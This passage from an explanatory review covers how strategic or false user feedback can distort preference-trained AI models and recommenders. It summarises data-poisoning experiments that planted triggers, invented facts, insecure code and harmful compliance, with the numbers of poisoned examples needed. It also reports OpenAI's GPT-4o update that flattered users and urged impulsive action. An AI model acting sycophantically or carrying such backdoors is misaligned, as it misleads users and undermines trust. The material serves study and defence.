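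- **People are patient.** If the decisions come one after another, people must care almost as much about later decisions as about early ones.

Later work confirms that much depends on what the organizer knows. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) studies a principal who delegates several decisions to someone better informed, and finds that linking the decisions brings no gain if the principal doesn't know how the circumstances of those decisions are related. The organizer may be able to learn some of the missing information over time. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) shows that a designer who starts with a roughly correct estimate of the distribution can improve it while keeping reports truthful. But this requires payments, which rise as the designer allows for larger errors in the estimate.

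### Steering an algorithm by resisting temptation

All these schemes assume that people's behaviour reflects what they want, unless they are trying to influence the result. That assumption is doubtful when an algorithm learns from how long people watch, listen or chat. For example, someone who wants calm music while working might still listen longer to a favourite singer whose songs are distracting, so an app that maximizes listening time will play that singer.

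*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) examines how far ahead a user in this situation must plan to steer the algorithm. In the model, the user's deliberate side decides whether to play an item, and their impulsive side decides how long to continue. The user can teach the algorithm to offer calm music by refusing the singer's songs, but gives up some enjoyment by doing so.

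Suppose a calm item is worth 10 points to the user and one of the singer's is worth 8. Refusing costs 8 points now and brings 10 points instead of 8 at every later step. If the user values each step at a fraction γ of the one before, refusing pays when 10γ is more than 8, so γ must be above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which must satisfy

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

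where *r<sub>b</sub>* is the value of the item the user really wants and *r<sub>a</sub>* is the value of the tempting one. In this case the user has to plan more than five steps ahead. If the singer's songs were worth 9 points, it would be more than ten. A user who plans less far ahead plays every song the algorithm offers and keeps getting the singer.

The burden also depends on other users. If a large enough share of users want calm music, the algorithm offers it from the start and nobody has to hold out for it. The condition on planning applies when that share is too small.

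A button for signalling disinterest can reduce the burden, even if clicking it is a nuisance. If the singer keeps people listening twice as long as calm music does, and a click loses the user 1 point, the required horizon falls from 5 steps to 3.5. The algorithm can learn from the click what the user wants, so the user can still enjoy some of the singer's songs without misleading it.

This strategic behaviour makes the data more accurate, because refusing a tempting song shows what the user values in the long run. A developer who filtered it out as manipulation would serve these users worse. But Shirali's results are purely theoretical, and they assume that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves. The algorithm also adapts to one user during a session, whereas RLHF ratings change a model that many people share.

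### How honest feedback can drive models apart

False feedback can make a model drift away from what most people want, but so can a feedback loop in which everyone is sincere. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, study what happens if people with different politics choose different AI models and each model learns from its own users.

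Two copies of the same model were trained on simulated feedback. The simulated users were 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans for one copy, and the reverse for the other. For each of 500 survey questions, the model wrote eight answers. Each simulated user then preferred an answer with the most support in their party, according to real surveys, over one with the least. No simulated user misreported their preferences, so the experiment isolates the effect of who gives the feedback.

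The researchers then tested both copies on 160 new questions that divide the parties sharply, with five runs for each of three open models. The two copies chose different answers to 41% of the questions with Qwen2.5-1.5B, 21% with GPT-OSS-20B and 12% with Mistral-7B. In every run, the copy trained mostly on Democrats' feedback gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats.

The effect also reached topics that the feedback hadn't covered. When the researchers removed a whole area, such as foreign policy, from the training questions, the two Qwen copies still disagreed on 34–40% of questions about that area, depending on the wording of the prompt. The other two models showed weaker and less consistent effects. The effects of false feedback can presumably spread in the same way.

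The size of the effect depends heavily on the training. With gentler settings, the Qwen and Mistral copies disagreed on only 3–4% of questions. More feedback on the same questions increased the disagreement. In a smaller version of Qwen, it rose from 21% with 10 simulated users per question to 33% with 50. Törnberg and colleagues also replaced part of each copy's feedback with feedback from the general population:

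| Share of feedback from the general population | Questions on which the copies disagreed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

The last row also helps to interpret the main experiment. That experiment had no pairs of copies trained on the same mix of users, so random differences in training could explain some of the disagreement. When both copies of the smaller model learned from the same population, they disagreed on only 3.8% of questions, which suggests that chance has a small effect. But the researchers ran each of these conditions only once.

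To study the loop over time, Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users and four models, all with political positions from −1 (left) to 1 (right). At each step, users tend to choose a model close to their own position. Each model then moves from its position *z* towards the average feedback *f̄* of its current users, while a second force pulls it back towards the centre:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \eta\,(\bar f_t - z_t) - \lambda z_t$$

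In the main simulation, η is 0.05 and λ is 0.01. The models start with small random differences, attract slightly different users, learn from them and move further apart. Their final positions depend strongly on their initial ones, with a correlation of 0.97. When the researchers shuffled the feedback so that each model learned from random users, most of the separation disappeared.

It is uncertain whether the same would happen in a real market. The human evidence comes from an experiment with 1,884 Americans, in which Republicans were more likely to choose Grok and Democrats to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10 percentage points at first and 20 in a later task that paid participants for accuracy. Nobody knows how large a political difference the participants perceived between the models, so these gaps are compatible both with simulations in which the models move apart and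 with simulations in which they don't. The main simulation assumes that users are about as sensitive to politics as the evidence allows.

The simulation didn't include false feedback, but its equation shows why users might be tempted to give it. Suppose a model's users have an average position of 0.32, which corresponds to a 90/10 split, and the same people keep using it. If they give honest feedback, the model settles at about 0.27 because of the pull towards the centre. If they all exaggerate their positions by a fifth, it settles at their true average of 0.32.

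If they later become honest again, the model moves back, covering half the distance in about 11 steps. But this assumes that nobody has switched models. If the exaggeration has attracted new users with more extreme views and driven moderate ones away, the honest feedback that follows will be more extreme too, and the model may never return to 0.27. A brief misreport can then have a lasting effect, especially if it happens early, when small differences between the models determine which users each one attracts.

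## Training experiments with deliberately false feedback

The simulated users in the experiment by Törnberg and colleagues were all sincere. Other researchers have trained models on deliberately falsified feedback to see how much a small amount of it can change a model. Their experiments imitate saboteurs more than strategic labelers, so the results may not apply to people who only want answers closer to their own taste.

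### Attackers who also write the answers

In early tests, the attacker could write answers as well as label them. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, tried to make a model praise or criticize a chosen subject, such as Coca Cola or refugees. They added false comparisons to two public preference datasets, equal to 1–5% of the original data. Most of these comparisons marked an answer that mentioned the subject in the desired tone as the better one. An attack counted as successful if such mentions increased during training and ended up in at least 10% of answers. This happened in 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, subject and tone. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In ten of the twelve attempts to plant praise, the model praised the subject in at least 95% of its answers, even when the question was unrelated to the subject.

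In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) altered 3% of a dataset in a similar way and tested 22 models. They wanted each model to mention a name such as Tesla whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. Mentions rose by less than 1 percentage point in the most resistant model and by about 82 points in the most vulnerable. Larger models weren't reliably safer. In Llama-3-8B, each extra percentage point of false data roughly quadrupled the mentions of Tesla.

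### False ratings from an ordinary user

Users can't normally write the answers they rate, so *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can only send prompts and click thumbs up or thumbs down. The attacker sometimes gets the model to give a false answer, and approves that answer when it appears.

The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 2,000 examples of feedback. Of these, 200 were false and the rest came from an ordinary public dataset. The training method, called KTO, learns directly from thumbs up and thumbs down, without a separate reward model. The false ratings promoted one of three things:

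| What the false ratings promoted | When the model chose between two given answers | When the model answered in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | It chose the false answer 51–65% of the time, up from 5% | Little or no effect |
| False financial news | It chose the false answer 81% of the time, up from 34% | Little or no effect |
| Insecure code | It chose the insecure version 53% of the time | It wrote insecure code 60% of the time |

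A model that guesses between two answers picks the false one half the time, so the rise from 5% to 51% shows that the ratings removed the model's resistance to the invented fact, but not that they made the model favour it. The 65% came from a variant in which the rated prompts also included a question like those in the test. After the attack, the model chose false news much more often than it would have by guessing, but it was already prone to choosing it before the attack.

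The results for open answers are much weaker, except for code. Even when 2,000 of 5,000 examples were false, the model still answered questions about the invented animal and the news as it had before. In a preliminary run with 5,000 false examples out of 10,000, it repeated false claims in 16% of its answers. Most people ask chatbots open questions, so for invented facts, open answers are a better guide to the danger than forced choices.

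Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something a model already does, such as using a careless setting in code, than to teach it something that contradicts its earlier training. Preference training can do both if the attacker has enough access. When the researchers put false question-and-answer examples directly into the training data, the model repeated the false claims in 93% of open answers. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap between judging answers and writing them. After training with 10% false comparisons, models gave the planted answers higher probabilities, but this carried over only partly to what they wrote.

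The effect also depends on the training method. Hillel and colleagues repeated the experiment with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers and also needs no separate reward model. They report false choices 11% of the time and false claims in 5% of open answers. They call these effects comparable to the main results, but 11% is far below the 51% in the main experiment. Using DPO doesn't make a model safe, though, because the attack by Fu and colleagues worked with it too, although their attacker had the advantage of writing the answers.

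In all these tests, scores on a short general-knowledge exam barely changed, so a developer who checked only such scores would not notice the false ratings.

### How many false examples it takes

A few false ratings still had a large effect when mixed with many honest ones. With 100 false examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without any false examples. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the false ratings all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings mostly concern other matters and do little to counteract them.

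Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Some of the training documents contained a certain phrase followed by gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

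Souly and colleagues found the same when they fine-tuned finished models, which means training them further on a smaller dataset. They taught Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase. The number of false examples needed changed little when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

They tentatively suggest that an attack may succeed once enough training steps have included false examples. A model learns in small steps, each based on a batch of examples, so packing many false examples into the same batch means they influence fewer steps. As this explanation predicts, doing so made each false example less effective. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which may offset the larger amount of clean data they are trained on.

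These experiments didn't use preference labels, and the evidence on those is mixed. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker may need to add a large number of comparisons to mislead RLHF. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues note in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that an earlier attempt to plant an all-purpose trigger through RLHF failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was false. The argument that the number of false comparisons matters more than their share of the preference data therefore depends largely on the forced-choice results of Hillel and colleagues.

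It is also unclear how long the damage lasts. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a trigger that made the model switch languages. Hillel and colleagues tested their models after one round of training, so their results don't show whether later honest ratings would undo the effect of the false ones.

### When clean data strengthens false data

Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples can make false ones more effective. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks for the name of a bird and gets a 19th-century name that nobody uses today. When Michael asked about other subjects, the model answered like someone from the 19th century only 8% of the time. After they added 20,000 examples in which other users got current bird names, the rate rose to 72%. Other users still rarely got such answers.

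The 600 examples alone don't show whether the old-fashioned answers depend on Michael asking or on the question being about birds. If the model connects them with birds, it behaves normally on other topics. In the added examples, other people ask about birds and get modern names, which leaves Michael as the explanation.

Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple formula for how much of the planted behaviour the model shows when it sees the trigger, which here is the name Michael:

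$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

The numbers of false and clean examples are *n<sub>p</sub>* and *n<sub>c</sub>*, and *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean tasks resemble those in the false examples. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. For illustration, Clarke and colleagues set *a* to 50 and *c* to 1,500. With 5,000 false examples and no clean ones, *L* is then about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%. But with only 100 false examples, *L* can't exceed about 6%, however much clean data the developer adds.

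These values roughly match the results of another of their experiments, which used 5,000 lists of numbers written by a model instructed to answer in German. A second model never spoke German after training on these lists alone, but it answered Michael in German 72% of the time when the training also included 100,000 ordinary lists.

A strategic labeler wants to change the answers that many people get, so a secret trigger is of little use. But a topic might act as a trigger, like the name Michael. If a group rewards one-sided answers about a local dispute, while honest labelers reward balanced answers about everything else, the model may learn to be one-sided only about that dispute. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a subject area could similarly act as the trigger when a model learns from several specialized models, but they didn't test this with preference labels. Their effect also appeared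 only in small models, and unrelated clean data usually weakened or eliminated it.

### Topics where honest labelers push back

None of the clean examples in the Michael experiments shows him getting a modern answer. Likewise, none of the ordinary ratings that Hillel and colleagues used concerned their invented animal. Strategic labelers usually face more opposing labels, because they misreport on questions where other people want something else and label accordingly.

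Suppose a group adds 100 false labels that favour answer *x* over answer *y*. If nobody else compares such answers, every label on the question favours *x*, whether the rest of the dataset holds 2,000 labels or 2 million. If other people do compare them, the share of false labels on the question matters. For example, if there are also 1,000 honest labels and 70% of them favour *y*, then *x* gets 400 of 1,100 labels and loses. The group would need more than 400 false labels to win, or more than 4,000 if there were 10,000 honest ones with the same split.

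An experiment with labels that do contradict each other supports the same conclusion. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on a public dataset after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of the pairs. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of pairs were swapped for a small model and 33% for a larger one. In the experiment on false news, 1% was enough for a large effect.

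Honest labels protect less well against false ones when opinion is almost evenly divided. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the small model's preference flipped in 40% of cases, compared with 23% when the swapped pairs were those with the largest gaps. In the earlier example of a political dispute, six false labels out of 200 were enough to give the group's side a majority.

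The experiments also exaggerate what a strategic labeler gains by lying, because they compare false feedback with no feedback from the attacker. Strategic labelers would still pull the model towards their own side if they labeled honestly. A saboteur may falsify every label, but in the political dispute only 60 of the group's 150 labels could be false, because its members honestly favoured their own side in the other 90.

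The experiments therefore probably overstate the danger for topics that many people on both sides rate, such as national politics, religion or famous public figures. They are more accurate for obscure companies, new products and small local disputes, although the forced-choice results still overstate how easy it is to plant invented facts. Insecure code is the most worrying case, because the false ratings affected the code that the model wrote and honest users are unlikely to correct this. The secure and insecure versions both work, and few users would notice the difference.

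Whether a topic is controversial matters less than whether people on both sides rate the model's answers about it. If residents are divided over a new road but only its supporters rate the answers, the training data will look unanimous.

### Can developers filter out false feedback?

Developers could try to identify unreliable users and discard their ratings. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing each user two answers from models of unequal quality. Attentive users should choose the better model's answer more often, while careless users pick at random. If the better model wins a share μ of careful comparisons, a user with attentiveness η picks its answer with probability

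$$P = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

An algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness from their choices, without using the prompts or answers. With μ = 0.74, for example, a fully attentive user picks the better model's answer about 37 times in 50, and a careless user picks it about 25 times.

In most of their experiments, Cai and Li simulated 400 users who each rated 50 pairs of answers. Another AI model supplied the choices users made when paying attention, and the rest were random. The researchers then trained a model with DPO, either on all the data or only on data from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. In four comparisons, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against its untrained version by 1 to 6 percentage points, for example from 58% to 64%. When both answers came from the same model, filtering didn't help, because attentive and careless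 users looked alike. Filtering by users' actual attentiveness would have raised the win rate from 59% to 67%.

This filter might catch someone who rates only planted answers, because that person would seem careless if each model were equally likely to produce the false one. But a strategic labeler could lie in 5 of 50 comparisons and judge the rest carefully. With μ = 0.74, this person would pick the better model's answer about 36 times instead of 37, and that number typically varies by 3 through chance. Forty such people could supply 200 false ratings, as many as in the main experiments of Hillel and colleagues, and most would probably pass the filter.

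Filtering can also exclude honest users' feedback. In its simplest form, the method assumes that attentive users all favour the better model to the same degree. A user who honestly likes both models' answers equally often therefore looks careless. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account, but people who ask the same questions can want different answers.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the labelers who gave the least consistent ratings, and the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that inconsistent ratings often don't express a real opinion, so some of these changes may be improvements. But a strategic labeler who always supports the same side rates very consistently, so this filter would keep them and give their ratings more weight.

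Looking for suspicious examples instead of suspicious people also has problems. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner and colleagues considered their false answers hard to detect because they closely resembled good ones. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that testing a batch of data alone can miss effects that appear only after a developer mixes it with other data. Keeping sources separate seems more promising. In *Best-of-Venom*, a reward model trained only on clean data rarely chose the planted answers until they made up most of the candidates. But this approach requires a trusted source of judgements, and the two sides of a contested topic may not agree on one.

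Developers can also keep all the labels and use training methods designed to tolerate some wrong ones. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found that accuracy falls sharply as the share of flipped labels grows, but less so with such methods. These methods may be less effective against deliberate attacks. In one test by Fu and colleagues, a version of DPO designed for mislabeled data lowered an attack's average success only from 30.0 to 28.6 points.

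### The missing experiment

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided how much of the feedback would be false and what it would promote. The results show how a given number of false labels can affect a model, but not how many people would submit them, or how much those people would distort their feedback if they would be affected by the trained model themselves.

To test how strategic feedback affects a trained model, researchers would have to recruit people with real, conflicting preferences and let them misreport if they wish. One group would know that their ratings would shape a model they will use. A similar group would rate the same answers without expecting to influence any model, so they would have no reason to misreport. The researchers would train one model on each group's ratings, then let people from both groups try both models without knowing which is which.

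Misreporting has done harm if the losses to people who prefer the second model are larger than the gains to the others. The researchers could then tell some participants how the training combines their ratings, show other participants what the rest reported, and repeat the process for several rounds to see whether the harm grows or fades.

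## Studies of people who try to steer an algorithm

People who try to steer the algorithms behind their music and video feeds decide for themselves whether to give false feedback. They have real preferences, but they can't see how the algorithm uses their feedback, so they act on guesses.

### An experiment with a music player

According to *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), developers usually assume that people's reaction to a recommendation depends only on what is recommended, not on how the algorithm works. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this assumption with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people online and analysed the behaviour of 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each participant listened to music in two five-minute sessions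 and could like, dislike, skip or restart each song.

The researchers told half of the participants that an algorithm would learn their taste and recommend music to them at the end, and the other half that the study was about what music the general population likes. Before the second session, they also told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to listening time. A third group got no such hint. The player actually chose songs at random for everyone, so the choice of songs can't explain systematic differences between the groups.

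Participants who thought that likes mattered liked or disliked 2.9 more songs than those without a hint. Participants who thought that listening time mattered liked or disliked 3.0 fewer. The two groups averaged 11.7 and 6.4 songs. The drop in the second group is more interesting because their hint didn't mention likes. They apparently clicked less because they thought it had little effect, which suggests that people normally click partly to influence the algorithm.

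The promise of personal recommendations led participants to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes and to skip three more songs within the first five seconds. Among people who used music services more than once a week, and so probably cared more about good recommendations, the promise raised likes and dislikes by 4.7, compared with 1.5 for everyone else.

So people adjust their feedback to what they believe about the algorithm. But Cen and colleagues counted clicks and couldn't observe what participants thought of the songs. Someone who clicks "like" on more of the songs they enjoy gives more feedback without giving false feedback.

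### What users say they do

After the experiment, participants described whether they try to influence algorithms in everyday life. About 47% clearly did, 28% didn't, and the other answers were unclear. These figures are rough because Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share of clear cases varied between sessions with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

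In *Recommending to Strategic Users*, Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) surveyed 100 American TikTok users and got a similar result. Nearly 60% said they did something to shape their feed. For example, 21% made sure to watch the kind of video they wanted more of, and 17% used likes, follows and similar signals. A few watched videos they didn't like so that TikTok wouldn't register a dislike of the whole category.

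Interviews give more detail about what people do but are less useful for estimating how common it is. *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (Ghori, Dehpanah and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 40 people recruited on Reddit, who probably knew more about technology than most. Even in this group, the majority did nothing about recommendations they disliked. Others searched for things to send a signal, deleted their history or switched to a second account. One person deliberately chose the opposite of what the system recommended.

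Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 users of Chinese platforms such as Douyin and Xiaohongshu, most of them aged 18 to 25. They use the term "intentional implicit feedback" for ordinary actions, such as clicking or scrolling, that people take in order to influence the algorithm. The most common ways to steer a feed were:

| Behaviour | Participants who mentioned it, out of 34 |
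|---|---|
| Marking a post as "Not interested" | 21 |
| Deliberately ignoring or swiping past a post | 20 |
| Searching for something new | 19 |
| Opening a post to get more like it | 14 |
| Leaving the platform for a while or switching to another | 12 |

Only two participants mentioned liking a post for this purpose. Most of the behaviour in the table is honest. Someone who swipes past a boring video to see fewer like it is giving accurate feedback. The survey figures of 47% and 60% cover everyone who tries to steer, including people who do so honestly, so the share who misreport must be smaller.

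### When a false signal carries a true message

One participant in the music experiment hated a song by the band Blink-182 but gave it a thumbs up to get more punk music. The rating misreported the participant's opinion of the song but gave the algorithm accurate information about their broader taste. On a personal feed, it may well improve recommendations and harm nobody. In the training data of a shared model, the same rating would raise the song's score for everyone, including other people who hate it.

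An honest rating can also mislead an algorithm. One of Ghori and colleagues' participants described how a listener might give a thumbs down to a band's cover of a song and then find the whole band gone from the playlist. A false thumbs up would have served that listener better. A user who gives one misreports so that the algorithm understands their taste, much like the listener in Shirali's model who refuses tempting songs to get calm music.

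In voting theory, cautious voters often vote honestly because they don't know the other ballots or the voting rule. People who steer their feeds seem less cautious, perhaps because a wrong guess does them little harm and they can try again. But they often have trouble telling whether a guess was right. One of Li and colleagues' participants had searched many times for one anime series and then moved on to another. The platform kept recommending the old series even after the participant searched for the new one. Other participants had to mark posts as "Not interested" several times before they noticed any change.

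None of these studies measured whether steering gets people better recommendations. In the music experiment, steering couldn't affect which songs people heard during the sessions, because the songs were random.

Haupt and colleagues use a mathematical model to study how steering can hurt other users, even on a platform designed only to please its users. The platform shows each new user a mix of videos, then bases its recommendations on which ones they play. Suppose most users like football, a minority likes hiking, and both groups enjoy 90% of comedy videos. If everyone plays what they enjoy, an interest in comedy doesn't reveal which group a user belongs to.

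Now suppose the hiking fans skip comedy videos to avoid being mistaken for football fans. If the platform treats those skips as sincere, it will infer that hiking fans dislike comedy. A new hiking fan who honestly plays a comedy video will then look like a football fan and may be shown football from then on. Because the earlier fans misreported their taste, newcomers who share it must either skip videos they would enjoy or risk being shown football.

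As one remedy, Haupt and colleagues propose promising users that the platform will ignore what they do with widely liked videos. Their survey suggests that some people would welcome this, since around 30% said they would watch a wider range of videos if TikTok had a private mode that didn't record their activity.

False ratings can also help people with unusual tastes. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses a recommender that learns from everyone's ratings but picks up only the strongest patterns in them. When everyone rates honestly, it can miss a minority's taste completely and recommend popular items that the minority dislikes. If majority users deliberately overrate the minority's favourites, the recommender can learn to offer those items to the minority. Under certain conditions, some people get better recommendations and nobody gets worse ones. But the majority users have to coordinate,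 mainly for other people's benefit.

### Who benefits from the effort

A thumbs up on a music service mostly changes what one person hears, while a rating that trains a shared chatbot changes everyone's answers very slightly. Suppose giving a rating takes effort worth 1 cent and improves the rater's own feed by 10 cents, so it is worth doing. If the rating instead trains a model with a million users, and the same 10 cents of benefit is spread evenly among them, the rater still spends 1 cent of effort but gets back only a hundred-thousandth of a cent. Someone who cares only about their own answers would then have no reason to give the rating.

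The surveys of people who steer their own feeds therefore probably overstate how many would try to steer a shared model. But a shared benefit discourages honest ratings too, and once someone has decided to rate, a false rating takes no more effort than a true one. Sharing the benefit should reduce the number of ratings, but not necessarily the proportion that are false. The people who still give ratings may do so out of habit, annoyance or loyalty to a cause, and those loyal to a cause have the most reason to misreport.

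Ratings of AI answers are rare. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined how 372 people used Cider Chat, a chat tool for software developers, over nine weeks. They gave a thumbs up or down on only about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%). The lack of personal benefit may be only one reason. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) reviewed feedback tools in 32 AI products and found that many were hard to find or unclear, and that companies paid too little attention to what users get out of giving feedback.

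Low participation limits the number of misreports but makes each one more influential. If most users rate 0.6% of the answers they get, someone who rates every answer has as much influence as about 170 of them. Even at this rate, a product that gives 100 million answers a day would collect about 600,000 ratings, and if only 1% were false, there would be 6,000 misreports. They would do less damage if they concerned many different topics or pushed in opposite directions.

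Users may also not know whether their feedback affects only their own results or everyone's. Participants in the music experiment seem to have carried over assumptions from services like Spotify. Someone who thinks a chatbot's thumbs down works the same way might give a false rating to improve the answers they get, and unknowingly help change everyone else's.

People also act for reasons other than their own benefit. The half of participants in the music experiment who expected no recommendations gave less feedback, but Cen and colleagues found no significant difference in how the two halves responded to the hints. Even people with nothing to gain seem to have adapted their feedback to what they thought the algorithm used. They may have wanted the study to succeed or taken the hints as instructions. One of Li and colleagues' participants swiped past posts instead of clicking "Not interested"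 because she thought that if many people clicked it, a post might not reach those who needed it.

Some people give up money to influence an AI. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the offer. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), players who were told that their choices would train an AI rejected unfair offers more often than other players did. Such a rejection fits the definition of a misreport if the player would otherwise have taken the money, but its purpose may be to make the AI fairer to everyone.

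The participants may also have had a simpler motive than steering the algorithm. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' university, WashU, Kool says they may not have been thinking about the future and may just have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The sums were only $1 to $6, according to the article, so rejecting an unfair offer didn't cost them much.

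This generosity may fade as each person's influence shrinks. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) varied how much each participant's decisions mattered for training an algorithm. When individual decisions mattered less, people chose more selfishly, and the resulting algorithms favoured selfish decisions. The researchers attribute this to a weaker sense of responsibility and rule out a change in incentives as the cause. With millions of raters, each person's influence is smaller still, so together they could make a model less considerate even if none of them is trying to manipulate it.

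### Raters without a settled preference

A misreport differs from what a person prefers, so someone who has no preference can't misreport. Ghafouri and colleagues, whose filter for inconsistent labelers changed many verdicts about harm, found signs that people often have no preference. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, they looked at 44 cases where the same person rated identical answers to identical prompts at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The average difference was 35 points. One person rated the same short greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

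The researchers judged that 25 of these 44 cases reflected no real opinion and 14 reflected opinions that people had formed on the spot. Only one seemed to reflect a real but unsettled attitude, and the other four looked like mistakes in doing the task. These proportions don't apply to ratings in general, because the researchers selected the cases for their inconsistency.

Wording can have a similar effect. PluriHarms is a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the ratings for three pairs of prompts, where the two prompts in each pair meant the same thing. In 17% of comparisons, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

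Inconsistent scores alone don't show whether a rater was being strategic. One person in PRISM rated a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues think different considerations came to mind each time. But someone who wanted the chatbot to take a clearer position could produce the same two scores by rating honestly at first, then exaggerating their dissatisfaction when the chatbot didn't change.

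Careless errors don't always cancel out on average, which makes them harder to tell from strategic ones. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters judged prompts to be 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half did. This pulled the overall average about 6.6 points below that of the more consistent half. One strategic rater in 15 could have the same effect by always reporting 0 instead of 100. A developer who sees only the lower average can't tell whether it comes from a small campaign or from many careless raters.

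Knowing more about the raters may not help much, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. Asking people the same question twice would reveal unstable opinions, but widely used preference datasets rarely include repeated questions. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), these datasets may not reliably record who gave each label.

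The experiment outlined earlier, which compares raters who know they will shape a model with raters who don't, could show how much strategic behaviour shifts ratings on average. But a developer still wouldn't know which individual ratings to discard.

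## Records from deployed AI systems

A company that trains a model on its users' ratings decides how much those ratings count without being able to see why users gave them. In April 2025 OpenAI gave user ratings a bigger role in training, and within days it had to withdraw the resulting model.

### The GPT-4o update

The update changed GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

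OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary signal, which had limited flattery.

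A small change in the weights given to different reward signals can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 3 points above the candid one. With weights of 80% and 20%, the candid answer leads by 0.2 points. With weights of 70% and 30%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, although nobody has changed a rating. The number of false ratings needed to change a model therefore depends on weights that users can't see and that the company can change with every version.

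Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that users misreported their preferences. They probably liked the agreeable answers they approved of. The episode matters here because people had rated particular answers, and the model then became more agreeable in conversations that nobody had rated. It is unclear how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself.

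The update also passed OpenAI's tests, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured flattery. In a trial with a small number of users, the new version did well on thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that has learned to get thumbs up should do well on a test that counts them. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released it. A trial like this could miss strategic ratings for the same reason, if the people who gave them also took part in the trial.

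OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

But OpenAI could act this fast because the fault showed up in all kinds of conversations. If false ratings had made the model one-sided about a single local dispute, few users would have noticed and the company might never have looked. Restoring the old model also doesn't delete the ratings, so a later version can still learn from them. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it would revise how it uses feedback and weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Such a change makes it harder for strategic users to apply what they learned from earlier versions.

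### Fifteen versions of Meta's chat characters

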